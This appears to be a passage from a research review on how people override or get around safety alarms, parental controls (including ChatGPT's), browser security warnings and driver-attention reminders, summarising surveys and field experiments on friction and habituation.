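According to the American Hospital Association (2025), some of these people believed they had set up the alerts correctly, and some cases may have contributed to serious harm, including deaths. The warning doesn't include the number of reports or device users, so nobody can calculate a rate from it.

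In most of these cases the user never decided to give up the alarm. Someone who silences a phone for a meeting may be thinking only of calls. Drivers can similarly lose emergency braking by switching off stability control. The FDA also notes that people turn on battery saving or a focus mode and later forget to turn it off.

The FDA advised users to check their alert settings at least once a month, and again after an update or a new accessory. It also told them to turn off automatic system updates until the device maker confirms that the new version is compatible. This advice leaves much of the work to patients and can delay the phone's other security fixes. The agency said it was working with manufacturers to test phone settings continuously. An app could also play a test alarm after each update and ask the user to confirm hearing it, which would catch some failures that the app can't detect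 by itself.

Almost all the other evidence here concerns trained staff who look after someone else. A nurse usually has colleagues nearby and an employer who can inspect the pump's records. A patient at home may be asleep and alone, or may silence an alarm to avoid waking a partner. But patients also know things the device doesn't, such as having drunk juice five minutes ago, and they have more at stake than anyone else. It is therefore hard to say whether home users would override alarms more often than nurses do. Hospital override rates can't be used as estimates for glucose monitors, and they are even less applicable to smoke alarms or cars.

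The base-rate explanation for false alarms carries over better because it doesn't depend on who hears the alarm. Manufacturers could also study how users respond. A glucose app can record its alerts and the readings that follow, so its manufacturer could check whether glucose stays low for longer after an alert when the user has had many needless alerts that week.

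## Who holds the override in parental controls, and do families use it?

A patient who silences a glucose alarm bears the risk themselves, while parental controls restrict the child and only the parent should be able to lift the restriction. Some employers handle AI agents similarly, with an administrator who sets limits for the staff.

eSafety's *Growing up online* (2026), from Australia's online safety regulator, uses the term "technical mediation" for parental controls and "restrictive mediation" for rules. A family can have a rule about phones at bedtime and no setting that enforces it, so surveys need to ask about the two separately.

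### What a parent can set, and how a child asks

A time limit closes an app, or the whole device, after a set number of minutes or at a set hour. A content filter blocks websites, apps or videos by topic or age rating. Purchase approval blocks a payment or download until the parent agrees. Activity reports list what the child used and for how long. They block nothing, so they are not interlocks, but they can alert a parent that an interlock has failed.

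Many controls let the child ask for an exception. With Apple's Ask to Buy, for example, a child who wants an app sends the parent a request, and the download starts only if the parent approves. A child who has used up the day's screen time can ask for more in much the same way.

When a parent grants twenty more minutes of screen time, that is an override. Removing the limit is a deactivation, and a child who gets past it without asking has found a workaround. The limit is therefore a soft stop for the parent and, if it works, a hard stop for the child. A low override rate may mean that the limits suit the family or that the child has stopped asking for more time.

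### How many families switch them on

Most of the figures come from surveys. The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), a non-profit whose members include Apple, Google and TikTok, surveyed about 4,000 parents and children in the United States and Australia (FOSI, 2026). Fortune (2025) covered the institute's American survey of the year before. *Children Easily Bypassing Parental Controls, ICO Finds* (Turner) describes a British survey of more than 4,000 children and their parents, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published in August 2026.

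| Source | Whom it covers | What counts as using controls | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOSI | US and Australian families with smartphone access, 2026 | Controls on the smartphone | 49% |
| Fortune | US parents, 2025 | Controls on tablets | About half |
| Fortune | US parents, 2025 | Controls on smartphones | 47% |
| Fortune | US parents, 2025 | Controls on games consoles | 35% |
| Turner | UK parents of children aged 8 to 17, 2026 | Any parental control or monitoring tool | 91% |

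The British figure is probably higher partly because the question was broader. A parent who only tracks a child's location might count as using a monitoring tool, but not as having controls on the phone. The British sample also included eight- and nine-year-olds, while FOSI's started at ten.

Parents are less likely to limit what older children do online. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey for the British government, found that 2% of parents of 11- and 12-year-olds made no attempt to limit what their child did online, compared with 6% for ages 13 to 15 and 22% for ages 16 and 17. Those limits include household rules, which are more common than parental controls. In FOSI's survey, 68% of families with smartphone access had at least one rule about using the device.

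Platforms' own counts can be far lower than survey figures, because each covers only that platform's tool. Evan Spiegel, the chief executive of Snap, told a US Senate hearing in January 2024 that about 400,000 American teenagers had linked their Snapchat account to a parent's. That was about 2% of Snapchat's roughly 20 million teenage users in the country. A parent who sets a time limit on the phone but doesn't use Snapchat's tool would count as a user of parental controls in the surveys but not in Snap's figure.

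Company figures are not always reliable either. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, fined TikTok £1.875 million in July 2024 for giving it inaccurate information about TikTok's parental controls (Ofcom, *Protecting children*).

### Protections that are already on

Snapchat's parental controls are opt-in and take effect only after a parent and a teenager link their accounts. Instagram introduced Teen Accounts in 2024, which apply protections to younger teenagers automatically. Meta, which owns Instagram, said in April 2025 that 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds in these accounts had kept the protections.

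Meta's figure doesn't show that teenagers like the settings. At that age, they need a parent's permission to loosen them, so the figure reflects both the default and the permission requirement. It also excludes any child Instagram mistakes for an adult. Still, the gap between 2% and 97% is too large to be explained by differences between the two apps alone, and car owners also tended to keep default settings.

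Researchers disagree about which way the industry is moving. *Empowered or overwhelmed?* (2026), by Parent Zone, a British organisation that advises families, describes a shift towards supervision by default and gives Teen Accounts as an example. LSE and the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights charity, concluded in a study that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat had moved from default protections towards tools such as parental controls. Both could be right if the companies put some accounts under supervision while making most of their new features optional.

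A protection can also be on without working. *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims* (Chen, 2026) describes a report that found half of the features meant to keep children safe on social media did not work as claimed. Neither surveys of parents nor counts of linked accounts would detect such failures.

### How often children get round them

In the ICO survey, 41% of children said they had tried to get round parental controls or monitoring. Of those, 49% said it was easy, which is about one in five of all the children surveyed.

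Other British surveys cover age checks, which a website or app imposes whether or not the parent has set anything up. BMG Research found that 39% of 11- to 17-year-olds had got past at least one, and another 14% had tried and failed. In Ofcom's *Children’s Online Experiences* (2026), only 5% of children said they had got round an age restriction, although 16% said they could.

BMG Research included simple checks that take the child's word for it, and most of the reported successes seem to have been against those. Its sample also started at age 11, while Ofcom's research covers children from age eight. But Ofcom's 5% looks low given that 45% of 8- to 12-year-olds in the same report said they used TikTok, which has a minimum age of 13. Some of them may have had a parent's help, or may not think of what they did as getting round anything.

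Some parents help their children get past age restrictions. According to Turner, 31% of parents in the ICO survey said they had done so. Research Live's *ICO finds growing gap between parental confidence and reality of children online* instead gives 31% as the share of children who had bypassed age checks, so it is uncertain what the figure measures. According to both, 64% of children whose parents had helped them would find a way past a check that blocked them from a service, compared with 52% of all children. A mother quoted by Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, had helped her child past a check to play a game because "I knew the game".

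She was making the kind of informed exception that overrides are meant to allow. If the service had let her approve the game from her own account, the approval would have covered only that game. When a parent instead shows a child how to get past a check, the child knows how to do it again.

In FOSI's survey, between 81% and 86% of parents and children in families with parental controls said the controls work, depending on the type. This is compatible with the ICO's figures, because a filter can work on most days for a child who once got past it. Families who found their controls useless may also have switched them off, which would exclude them from FOSI's percentages.

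### Do controls help children?

The evidence that parental controls help is weaker than the evidence that families use them. Project MYST, an internal Meta study carried out with the University of Chicago, came to light during a trial in Los Angeles County. According to Geo News' *Parental control ineffective to curb kids' social media addiction*, the study found that supervision and controls such as time limits had minimal effect on teenagers' compulsive use of social media. Teenagers who had been through stressful events found it harder to moderate their use.

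In a survey of 248 American parents of middle-school children, those who set more rules and limits also reported more problematic internet use by their children, according to Newswise.

Neither result proves that controls are useless or harmful. Parents often set a limit because a child is already online too much, which would make limits look ineffective, or even damaging, in any comparison that didn't assign them at random. In the American survey, the same parents reported both the limits and the problems, so a worried parent may have reported more of both. A time limit that does little about compulsive use may still keep a phone out of a bedroom at night.

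In polling cited by Parent Zone, around a third of parents said that limiting their child's time online led to conflict. Privacy is a likely reason, since 86% of the children in BMG Research's survey said the privacy of their online activity was important to them. In interviews for the ICO, many parents said they felt resigned rather than empowered, and most found controls hard to keep up as their children became more independent.

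The main argument for setting controls together with a teenager is that a 16-year-old who thinks a limit is unfair has a motive to defeat it and often the ability. A teenager who helped choose the limit has less reason to get around it, and can say when the filter blocks homework. *Parental Media Literacy*, a British qualitative study, found that parents of older children already relied more on communication and collaboration, while parents of younger children were more confident about monitoring.

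The ICO found that children who discussed online privacy with their parents every week were more likely to feel that privacy settings kept them safe. This doesn't show that the settings actually protected them, and families who talk every week probably differ in other ways too. A better test would randomly assign parents either to agree on limits with their children or to set them alone, then count how often the children got around the limits over the following months.

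### Parental controls in ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*, either the parent or the teenager can send an invitation to link their accounts, and the other has to accept it. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists the settings the parent can then change. They cover ordinary chat and ChatGPT Work, which can run code and browse websites.

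| Setting | When the accounts are first linked |
|---|---|
| Extra filter for sensitive content | On |
| Safety notifications to the parent | On |
| Voice and image generation | Available |
| Internet access for code that ChatGPT Work runs | Available |
| ChatGPT Work's built-in browser | Available |
| Quiet hours, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT | None set |
| Study mode for new conversations | Off |

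A parent who links the accounts and changes nothing gets the content filter and the notifications, but no time limit and no restriction on what the agent can do online. The labels could confuse people, because turning off the content filter removes a protection while turning off the browser adds one. Blocking internet access for code doesn't block the browser, search or connected apps, so a parent who wants to keep the agent offline has to change several settings.

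While the accounts are linked, the teenager can't change the settings that the parent manages, but either of them can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does, the parent can no longer manage the settings. OpenAI doesn't prevent the teenager from using this override, but it notifies the parent.

Notifying parents may deter teenagers almost as well as a stronger barrier, judging by teenagers' own answers. Among children who had got past an age check, 39% told BMG Research that parental notification would put them off, compared with 44% for harder checks and 40% for a permanent ban. But most of them have probably never had a parent notified this way, and a notice achieves nothing if the parent doesn't respond. There is also a case for letting teenagers leave parental controls openly, since those who can't might use an account their parents don't know about.

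Unlinking also stops the safety notifications. OpenAI may send these when trained reviewers identify a serious concern about self-harm or signs of disordered eating, or when it deactivates the teenager's account over conversations about violence. The notifications describe the type of concern but don't include any of the conversation, and parents can't read chats at any other time either. That privacy may persuade some teenagers to stay linked. But a teenager in crisis who doesn't want a parent to know has a strong reason to unlink, and the parent is then told only that the accounts are no longer linked.

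OpenAI's systems also remove ChatGPT's parental controls when they identify a linked user as 18 or older, and they notify both the parent and the user. If they mistake a younger teenager for an adult, the restrictions the parent chose end even though nobody in the family decided to lift them.

Independent testing has been limited. In October 2025, soon after OpenAI launched its parental controls, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported getting around them within minutes. One person's test can't show how many teenagers would manage it, and OpenAI has since added settings.

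Many parents may never link accounts. In FOSI's survey, 27% of parents said their child had used generative AI in the past week, while 38% of children said they had. Parents who don't know their child uses a chatbot have no reason to send an invitation, although the teenager can send one instead.

### The work of setting up and saying yes

To measure how much effort setup takes, Parent Zone created new accounts for an adult and a 13-year-old and opened every option. A researcher took three and a half hours to find and activate 966 tools across 13 services, including ChatGPT. That is about 13 seconds per tool, which leaves little time to consider whether a setting suits the child. Most were general tools for any user, such as blocking and muting, rather than parental controls.

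On the eight platforms that Parent Zone had also tested in 2023, the number of tools rose from 121 to 747, but the real increase was smaller because the organisation had started counting the options within a bundle separately. The same exercise took three and a half hours, down from seven in 2023. That time excludes the controls on the phone itself, such as Apple's and Google's, and registering as a parent on X. X asks for the parent's formal identification and the child's birth certificate, and says that processing can take up to 60 days.

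Parent Zone recommends fewer, non-overlapping tools with the same names on every platform. Good defaults would probably help more, because they also protect children whose parents never open the settings. Fortune reported that some American parents ask their children to help set up the controls. This can be a good way to agree on limits, but the child may then understand the controls better than the parent does.

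Once the controls are on, the parent has to answer requests. Suppose a ten-year-old sends 200 a year and a careful parent would refuse four. A parent who approves them all unread makes the same decision as the careful one 98% of the time. Refusing is also harder in the moment because the child is often standing there and may argue, while the harm from a bad approval is uncertain and comes later. Drivers don't face this pressure with speed assistance, since no passenger complains each time the limiter stays on.

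It is still unclear how often parents approve requests without reading them, because the surveys cover whether families have controls, not how parents respond to requests. The ICO's interviews include an example of a child doing this. Theo, aged eight, said "I just pressed consent" to make a pop-up go away, and so agreed to share his precise location with 141 vendors and 71 advertising partners.

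Designers could reduce the number of requests by letting parents settle routine ones in advance. A child might get an extra hour a week without asking, and need approval only for a new app, a new contact or a payment. The parent would then see perhaps one request a week instead of four, and a larger share of requests would deserve careful attention. Companies that run these systems could use their own records to check whether this works, by comparing how quickly parents approve requests, and how often they refuse them, before and after the change.

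## How much does friction change people's decisions?

Little is known about how parents respond to requests, but browser makers have logged millions of responses to security warnings. They have also shown different versions of the same warning to randomly chosen users, whereas counting buttons and menus in cars only allowed comparisons between car models.

### What proceeding past a warning means

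When a web address begins with "https", the browser encrypts the connection and checks the site's certificate, a digital document used to verify the site's identity. If the check fails, the browser stops and shows a certificate warning. An attacker on a café's wifi or a government that controls the network may be intercepting the connection, or the site's owner may have let the certificate expire. The browser usually can't distinguish these cases, so it lets the user decide whether to proceed. If someone proceeds during a real attack, the attacker can read or alter what passes over the connection, including data already in the user's account, such as old emails.

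Browsers also warn people about sites that Google has listed as spreading malware or phishing for passwords. Nearly all of these warnings are correct, so almost nobody should override them. Certificate warnings are false much more often.

### How often people proceeded

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how people responded to 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox, using the browsers' own usage reports.

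| Warning | Firefox: share of warnings overridden | Firefox: clicks needed | Chrome: share of warnings overridden | Chrome: clicks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 1 | 23.2% | 2 |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 1 | 18.0% | 2 |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 3 | 70.2% | 1 |

Most people heeded the warning in five of the six cases, which surprised researchers used to worse results from laboratory studies. In one earlier laboratory study, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, for example because they felt safe there. The Firefox certificate figure has the weakest evidence in the table because it comes from about 11,000 warnings, shown to people who had chosen to use pre-release versions.

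Chrome's designers added a second click to malware and phishing warnings to deter overrides, yet Chrome users overrode those warnings more often than Firefox users, who needed only one click. For certificate warnings, Firefox required three clicks, and its users overrode them far less often than Chrome users did. But about 85% of the Firefox users who reached the last of the three steps completed it. Akhawe and Felt suggested that people decide once, when they see a warning, and then click as many times as they have to.

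The two browsers had different users and different-looking warnings, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of a click. Researchers had to vary the warning within one browser to do that.

### What Chrome's experiments changed

In August 2013, Chrome randomly assigned some of its users to one of seven certificate warnings. *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, 2014) reports how these users responded to 130,754 warnings. They overrode 67.9% of the warnings that used the usual design. Adding a drawing of a policeman, a criminal or a red traffic light changed that rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

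Users overrode a copy of Firefox's warning less often, 56.1% of the time. Removing the warning's picture of a human figure made no difference, and neither did redrawing the warning in Google's house style. The researchers concluded that Firefox's wording, layout or choice of default button was probably responsible for the lower rate.

A second experiment tested wording and design separately. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) replaced Chrome's technical explanation with one plain sentence saying that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards. They also redesigned the page to favour the safe choice, with a bright blue button for leaving and a grey text link for proceeding that appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced".

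| Wording | Design | Share of warnings heeded | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| New | Old | 32.1% | 67.9% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% | 46.7% |

The new wording alone changed the result by about one percentage point, and the new design changed it by another 26 points. When Google released the grey version to everyone, the share of warnings that users overrode fell from 63% to 38%. It was still 39% several months later, so novelty can't explain the drop.

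The researchers mainly wanted people to understand the warning, and they largely failed. In a survey, they asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email. Only 49.2% of the people who saw the new text chose "a hacker might read your email" over "your computer might get malware". That was better than the 37.7% for the old text, but no better than guessing. With either text, most people also overestimated how much of their data was at risk.

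Felt and colleagues blamed conflicting design advice. A warning should be short and free of jargon, but also specific, and it is hard to explain in one short paragraph who might be listening, to what, and how likely that is. Users also leave little time to explain. Chrome users decided within 2.1 seconds for half of certificate warnings, and in 2013 they clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of all such warnings.

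The redesign therefore changed people's behavior much more than their knowledge. That makes the lower override rate harder to judge, because the researchers didn't know which warnings came from real attacks. Some of the additional people who turned back avoided an attacker, and others gave up on a harmless site with an expired certificate.

### Five kinds of friction

Friction can come from extra steps, a delay, a less visible option, having to type a confirmation or state a reason, or having to take in information about the specific risk. Real designs usually combine several of these.

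Simple extra steps have little effect on people who have already started to bypass a warning. In the 2014 experiment, 98% of those who took the first step past the Firefox-style warning also took the second. Firefox's final step was a more complicated pop-up with technical details, and about 15% turned back there. Neither figure includes people who looked for a way to proceed, didn't see one and left, so together they may understate the effect of a multi-step design.

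None of the Chrome experiments tested a forced delay by itself. People who left a certificate warning took longer than those who proceeded. Nearly half of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds, while nearly half of those who proceeded did so within 1.5 seconds. But cautious people may simply read for longer, in which case a forced delay would not make the others cautious. Felt and colleagues cite experiments by Bravo-Lillo and others in which small hurdles in software installation dialogs improved people's decisions, and suggest that extra time spent looking at the warning is one of several possible reasons.

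Making the unsafe option less visible has the strongest support, based on the 26-point effect of the 2015 redesign. That redesign also made the safe button brighter and added a click, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from hiding the link. Hiding it can also go too far. In an earlier laboratory study, some participants asked to switch browsers because they found Firefox's multi-step warning too complicated to get past. Chrome's team checked its help forum for similar complaints about the new design and found none, although people who simply moved to another browser wouldn't have posted there.

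The browser experiments did not test making people type a confirmation or give a reason. Hospitals have more experience with asking for reasons, and doctors in the kidney-disease example still overrode about 60% of alerts when they had to pick a reason from a list. Two recent experiments add friction to tasks other than overriding a warning. *Pedagogical Friction in Password Creation* (2026) includes a condition in which people must acknowledge guidance before continuing, and *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) uses friction to teach people what they are agreeing to. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025) is somewhat closer to overriding a warning because it covers tasks that help people spot phishing links by examining the address. Such a task could work better than typing "yes", because someone who has to work out where a link leads may notice that it is the wrong place.

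The evidence on specific information is mixed. In 2013, Chrome named the type of certificate error in the main text of its warning, and users overrode 57.4% of warnings about expired certificates and 81.8% of those about an issuer the browser didn't trust. Firefox didn't show the error type until its last pop-up, where 80% to 88% of people confirmed the override for each of the common errors. People seem to use details they see early. But Chrome treats an untrusted issuer as the most serious of its three common errors, so the details didn't necessarily lead people to safer choices. The 2015 experiment doesn't resolve this, because its new wording was both simpler and less specific about the error than the old text.

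*Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026) reports a large field experiment on the wording of warnings. A search engine on Tor, an anonymity network, responded to searches for child sexual abuse material with a warning and links to help. All the redesigned messages led more people to click through to help than a neutral message did, but the rate of banned searches across the platform did not detectably change.

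A designer first has to decide whether to interrupt the user at all. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory test in which 60 people received simulated phishing emails. Among those who clicked the links, the phishing succeeded with 90% of people who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, 45% of those who saw its interrupting warning, and nobody who saw Firefox's interrupting warning. The sample was small, but the gap between the two Internet Explorer groups is large.

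### What ten extra seconds would cost

Friction also affects people who are right to override. If most warnings are false, those people learn that clicking through is nearly always harmless, and they may do it faster the next time. Consistent with this, Akhawe and Felt found that Chrome users overrode the most common certificate error most often and most quickly. But the same pattern could arise if many people regularly visited a harmless site with a faulty certificate and recognised the warning.

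A rough calculation shows how large the cost can be. Suppose users make 1,000 overrides, of which 20 are dangerous, and a designer adds ten seconds to each. That takes 10,000 seconds in total, or about 2 hours 47 minutes. If the friction deters a share *d* of people, then

time per dangerous override prevented = 10,000 seconds / (20 × *d*)

Nobody has measured *d* for a ten-second delay. The calculation can use rough bounds of 2%, the share of people who turned back at the second click in Chrome's experiment, and 15%, the share who turned back at Firefox's pop-up.

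| | 2% deterred | 15% deterred |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous overrides prevented | 0.4 | 3 |
| Harmless overrides prevented | 19.6 | 147 |
| Time per dangerous override prevented | 6 hours 57 minutes | 56 minutes |

Fifty-six minutes of waiting, spread over hundreds of people, is a small burden if it stops a thief from emptying a bank account, but a large one if it only prevents a minor leak. The middle row may be the bigger problem. At either rate, the friction stops 49 harmless overrides for every dangerous one, and each person stopped from making a harmless override can't do what they wanted on the site.

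That ratio holds only if the friction deters dangerous and harmless overrides equally. If it helped people recognise danger, and deterred 15% of the dangerous overrides but only 2% of the harmless ones, it would stop about seven harmless overrides for each dangerous one. Information that helps people tell the two apart could therefore be more useful than a longer wait, provided people read it.

Making warnings more accurate helps without relying on people's attention. If the designer removed the warnings that led to half of the harmless overrides, the time lost at 15% deterrence would fall from 56 minutes to 28, and 490 people would no longer see a pointless warning.

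### Fewer warnings first

The usual reply to the objection is that designers should cut false and repeated warnings before adding friction to the rest. Until 2015, Chrome discarded a user's decision to override a certificate warning when the browser closed, so a regular visitor to a misconfigured site might see the same warning every day. To test a way of reducing these repeats, Weinberger and Felt (2016), in *A Week to Remember*, randomly assigned users to versions of Chrome that stored the decision for different lengths of time.

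| How long Chrome remembered an override | Share of warnings overridden | Share who changed their minds when the warning returned |
|---|---|---|
| Until the browser closed | 44% | 16% |
| One day | 37% | 16% |
| One week | 30% | 21% |
| One month | 26% | 26% |
| Three months | 25% | 26% |

Saving users' decisions for a week reduced the override rate by 14 percentage points without any change to the warning. This doesn't prove that people became more careful. Suppose 100 warnings lead to 56 refusals and 44 overrides. If the browser stops showing 20 warnings that people would have overridden again, the override rate falls from 44% to 30% (24 of 80), although nobody has made a different decision. The change still spares users 20 interruptions that would probably have achieved nothing.

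The last column shows the risk of remembering a decision for a long time. Someone who overrides a warning on Tuesday and turns back on Thursday may have made a mistake the first time, and a browser that remembers decisions for three months would not have shown them the second warning. Weinberger and Felt chose one week as a compromise, and Chrome adopted it in September 2015.

Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users as they encountered real warnings. Users' reasons for heeding or overriding a warning varied with the situation, and no single failure, such as habituation, dominated, so showing fewer warnings won't solve everything.

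In October 2026 Chrome began asking all users for permission before it connects to a public site without encryption. Until then it had only labelled such pages "Not Secure". In *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain that people can miss the label, and that it appears only after the connection has exposed their data.

Google waited until warnings about unencrypted connections would be rare. According to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), encrypted connections rose from about 30% to 45% of page visits in 2015 to between 95% and 99% around 2020. Warning about every unencrypted visit would still have interrupted users about once in 50 page loads. Chrome therefore doesn't warn about private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router, or repeat the warning for sites the user visits regularly.

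Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*, reports that a site's permission lapses only after the user has not visited it for at least two weeks. Nearly 95% of desktop users see no insecure-site warnings in a given week, and fewer than 1% see three or more. These figures measure how often people see warnings, not how often they override them.

The new warning is also easier to override than the 2015 certificate warning was. In the version Google showed in 2025, "Continue to site" is a visible button beside "Return", and users can turn the warnings off in the settings. That seems reasonable for a connection that is unprotected but usually not under attack.

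Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will also show a full-page warning for sites whose certificates depend on a particular type of older signing key. Google has contacted the organisations that issue these certificates and told site owners to replace them before then. If an owner misses the deadline, visitors will see the warning even if nobody is attacking the connection.

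## How do users adapt over months of use?

Chrome's redesigned certificate warning still worked several months after its release. But Google counted warnings across all users, so its figures can't show whether a person who sees the warning every week starts to ignore it. Researchers have to follow the same people over time to find that out.

A user's behaviour can change for at least four reasons, and each leaves different evidence.

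| Change | What happens | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The response to a signal weakens as it repeats | Attention recovers after a rest, or when the signal looks different |
| Learning | The user works out when and how the system acts | Behaviour shifts again when the designer changes the timing or the rules |
| Over-reliance | The user expects more of the system than it can do | The user misses its failures and gets questions about its limits wrong |
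| Risk compensation | The user takes more risk because the safeguard is there | Riskier behaviour appears with the system on and stops with it off, even among users who know its limits |

Over-reliance and risk compensation are the hardest to tell apart. A driver who reads a phone while the car steers may believe the car can handle anything, or may know it can't and accept the risk. A camera records the same behaviour in both cases, so researchers also have to ask drivers what they think the system can do.

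### How quickly warnings fade

Anderson, Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at repeated security warnings. Schneier (2015), in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, quotes their main result, a "dramatic drop" in activity in the visual processing centres after the second exposure.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues then studied habituation over a five-day working week in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). They scanned 15 people at the same time each day. In each session, the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each. Of these, 160 were security warnings, and the participants rated how serious each warning was. An eye tracker counted their fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one point.

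Both brain activity and eye fixations fell as warnings repeated within a day. Participants made about 0.25 fewer fixations at each repeat. Each warning appeared four times a day, so the daily loss was about 0.76. Overnight they regained 0.37, roughly half. The rest of the loss carried over, and the average fell from 9.1 fixations on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. The eye tracking suggested that the overnight recovery also weakens with time, but the brain scans showed no reliable trend.

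Half the warnings changed appearance between showings, by adding a symbol, turning the background red, jiggling or zooming in. Attention to these fell more slowly than attention to the unchanging warnings, both within a day and across days, but it recovered no better overnight.

People can pay less attention to warnings without making worse decisions, because they may recognise a warning at a glance and still obey it. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a three-week field experiment in which 102 students installed and ranked three apps each weekday on their own phones, using a store that the researchers secretly controlled. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app wanted. The researchers had told participants to refuse four permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card, and had tested them on these four. Participants saw about five warnings a day, roughly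 a third of which included a forbidden permission.

Students whose warnings always looked the same refused 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% after three weeks. Students whose warnings kept changing also started at 87%, but still refused 76% after three weeks.

Habituation may not explain the whole fall. Nothing bad happened to anyone who installed a risky app, so participants may have learned that the warnings were false alarms, which the researchers call the "crying wolf" effect. They may also have tired of finding another app for the day's task whenever they refused one. These reasons applied equally to both groups, so they can't easily explain the 21-point gap between them, but they could explain some of the 11-point fall among students who saw changing warnings.

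The benefit of changing a warning's appearance might also wear off. The researchers used 16 versions and changed the set every four days to keep it fresh, but nobody knows whether that would still work after a year. Users might find it harder to spot a fake warning if the real one has no fixed appearance.

Habituation can spread to warnings a person has never seen. In an online experiment, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, found that people who had grown used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a one-time security warning and obeyed it less. The effect depended on how similar the two looked, and fatigue did not explain it. A follow-up, also called *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study with the same pattern. Giving the security warning a distinct look or a different way of responding reduced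 the carry-over. A designer can therefore weaken a rare, serious warning by using the same box for routine messages.

### Learning the rhythm of a reminder

Partial automation steers the car and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Because drivers' attention tends to wander, most of these systems include attention reminders.

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) recorded 14 people with no experience of partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Its Autopilot required hands on the wheel. If the sensor didn't detect them, the car flashed a reminder. A driver who failed to respond, usually within about 15 seconds, then heard warning sounds. If the driver still didn't respond, the car slowed down and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

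| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts, all drivers | 9 | 1 |
| Average length of a first-stage reminder | 3.45 seconds | 3.08 seconds |

First-stage reminders ended sooner and escalations fell by 64%, whereas drivers who were mainly habituating to the signal should have responded more slowly and let more reminders escalate. The drivers seem to have learned how long they could wait before the system became unpleasant.

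Drivers spent more time with both hands off the wheel around first-stage reminders in week 4 than in week 1. The share of time rose by 33 percentage points, measured from ten seconds before a reminder until ten seconds after it. The shares of time spent on activities unrelated to driving and on looking away from the road each rose by 9 points. Drivers who took their hands off the wheel again after a reminder ended did so about a second sooner than in week 1. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), some drivers used what they knew about the timing of reminders to continue distracting activities.

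A manufacturer would therefore see a large improvement if it tracked only escalated reminders, but worsening behaviour if it tracked first-stage reminders. Frequent short lapses could be safer than a few long ones, but the study could not measure the effect on crashes.

The sensor may have encouraged this adaptation. In about half the first-stage reminders with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel. Drivers who get reminders while obeying the rule learn to trigger the sensor, which they can do without watching the road.

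With only 14 participants, a few people can strongly affect the results, and one driver caused 12 of the 16 lockouts. The researchers could not determine where drivers were looking during about a third of the first-stage reminders. They also analysed only the periods around reminders, so the figures don't show how attentive drivers were over a whole trip.

### Distraction over four weeks

A second study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), measured distraction throughout drives on motorways and similar roads. The researchers lent 29 people a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system, for four weeks. They measured the share of time drivers spent on tasks that need the hands and usually the eyes, such as handling a phone, eating or grooming. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the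 researchers divided the drivers into three groups.

| Group | No automation, weeks 1–2 | No automation, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: before the updates (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B: after one update (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C: after both updates (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B at first behaved more carefully with Pilot Assist than without it, and then less carefully, which is consistent with growing reliance. But the later figures are uncertain because these drivers used the system so little. In the second fortnight, group A's figure comes from one hour of driving with it in total, and group B's 24.7% from about 36 minutes. Group B's increase was statistically significant and group A's was not. Groups A and C also became more distracted when driving without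 automation, which suggests that some of the change came from getting used to a borrowed car fitted with cameras.

Group C had nearly eight hours of Pilot Assist in the second fortnight, and its drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the beginning. They also did more motorway driving. Their training script stressed the benefits of the automation, while the other two groups' scripts stressed its limits. Reagan and colleagues could not separate these influences from the software updates. If the training caused the difference, a salesperson's introduction could affect a driver's attention as much as weeks of experience.

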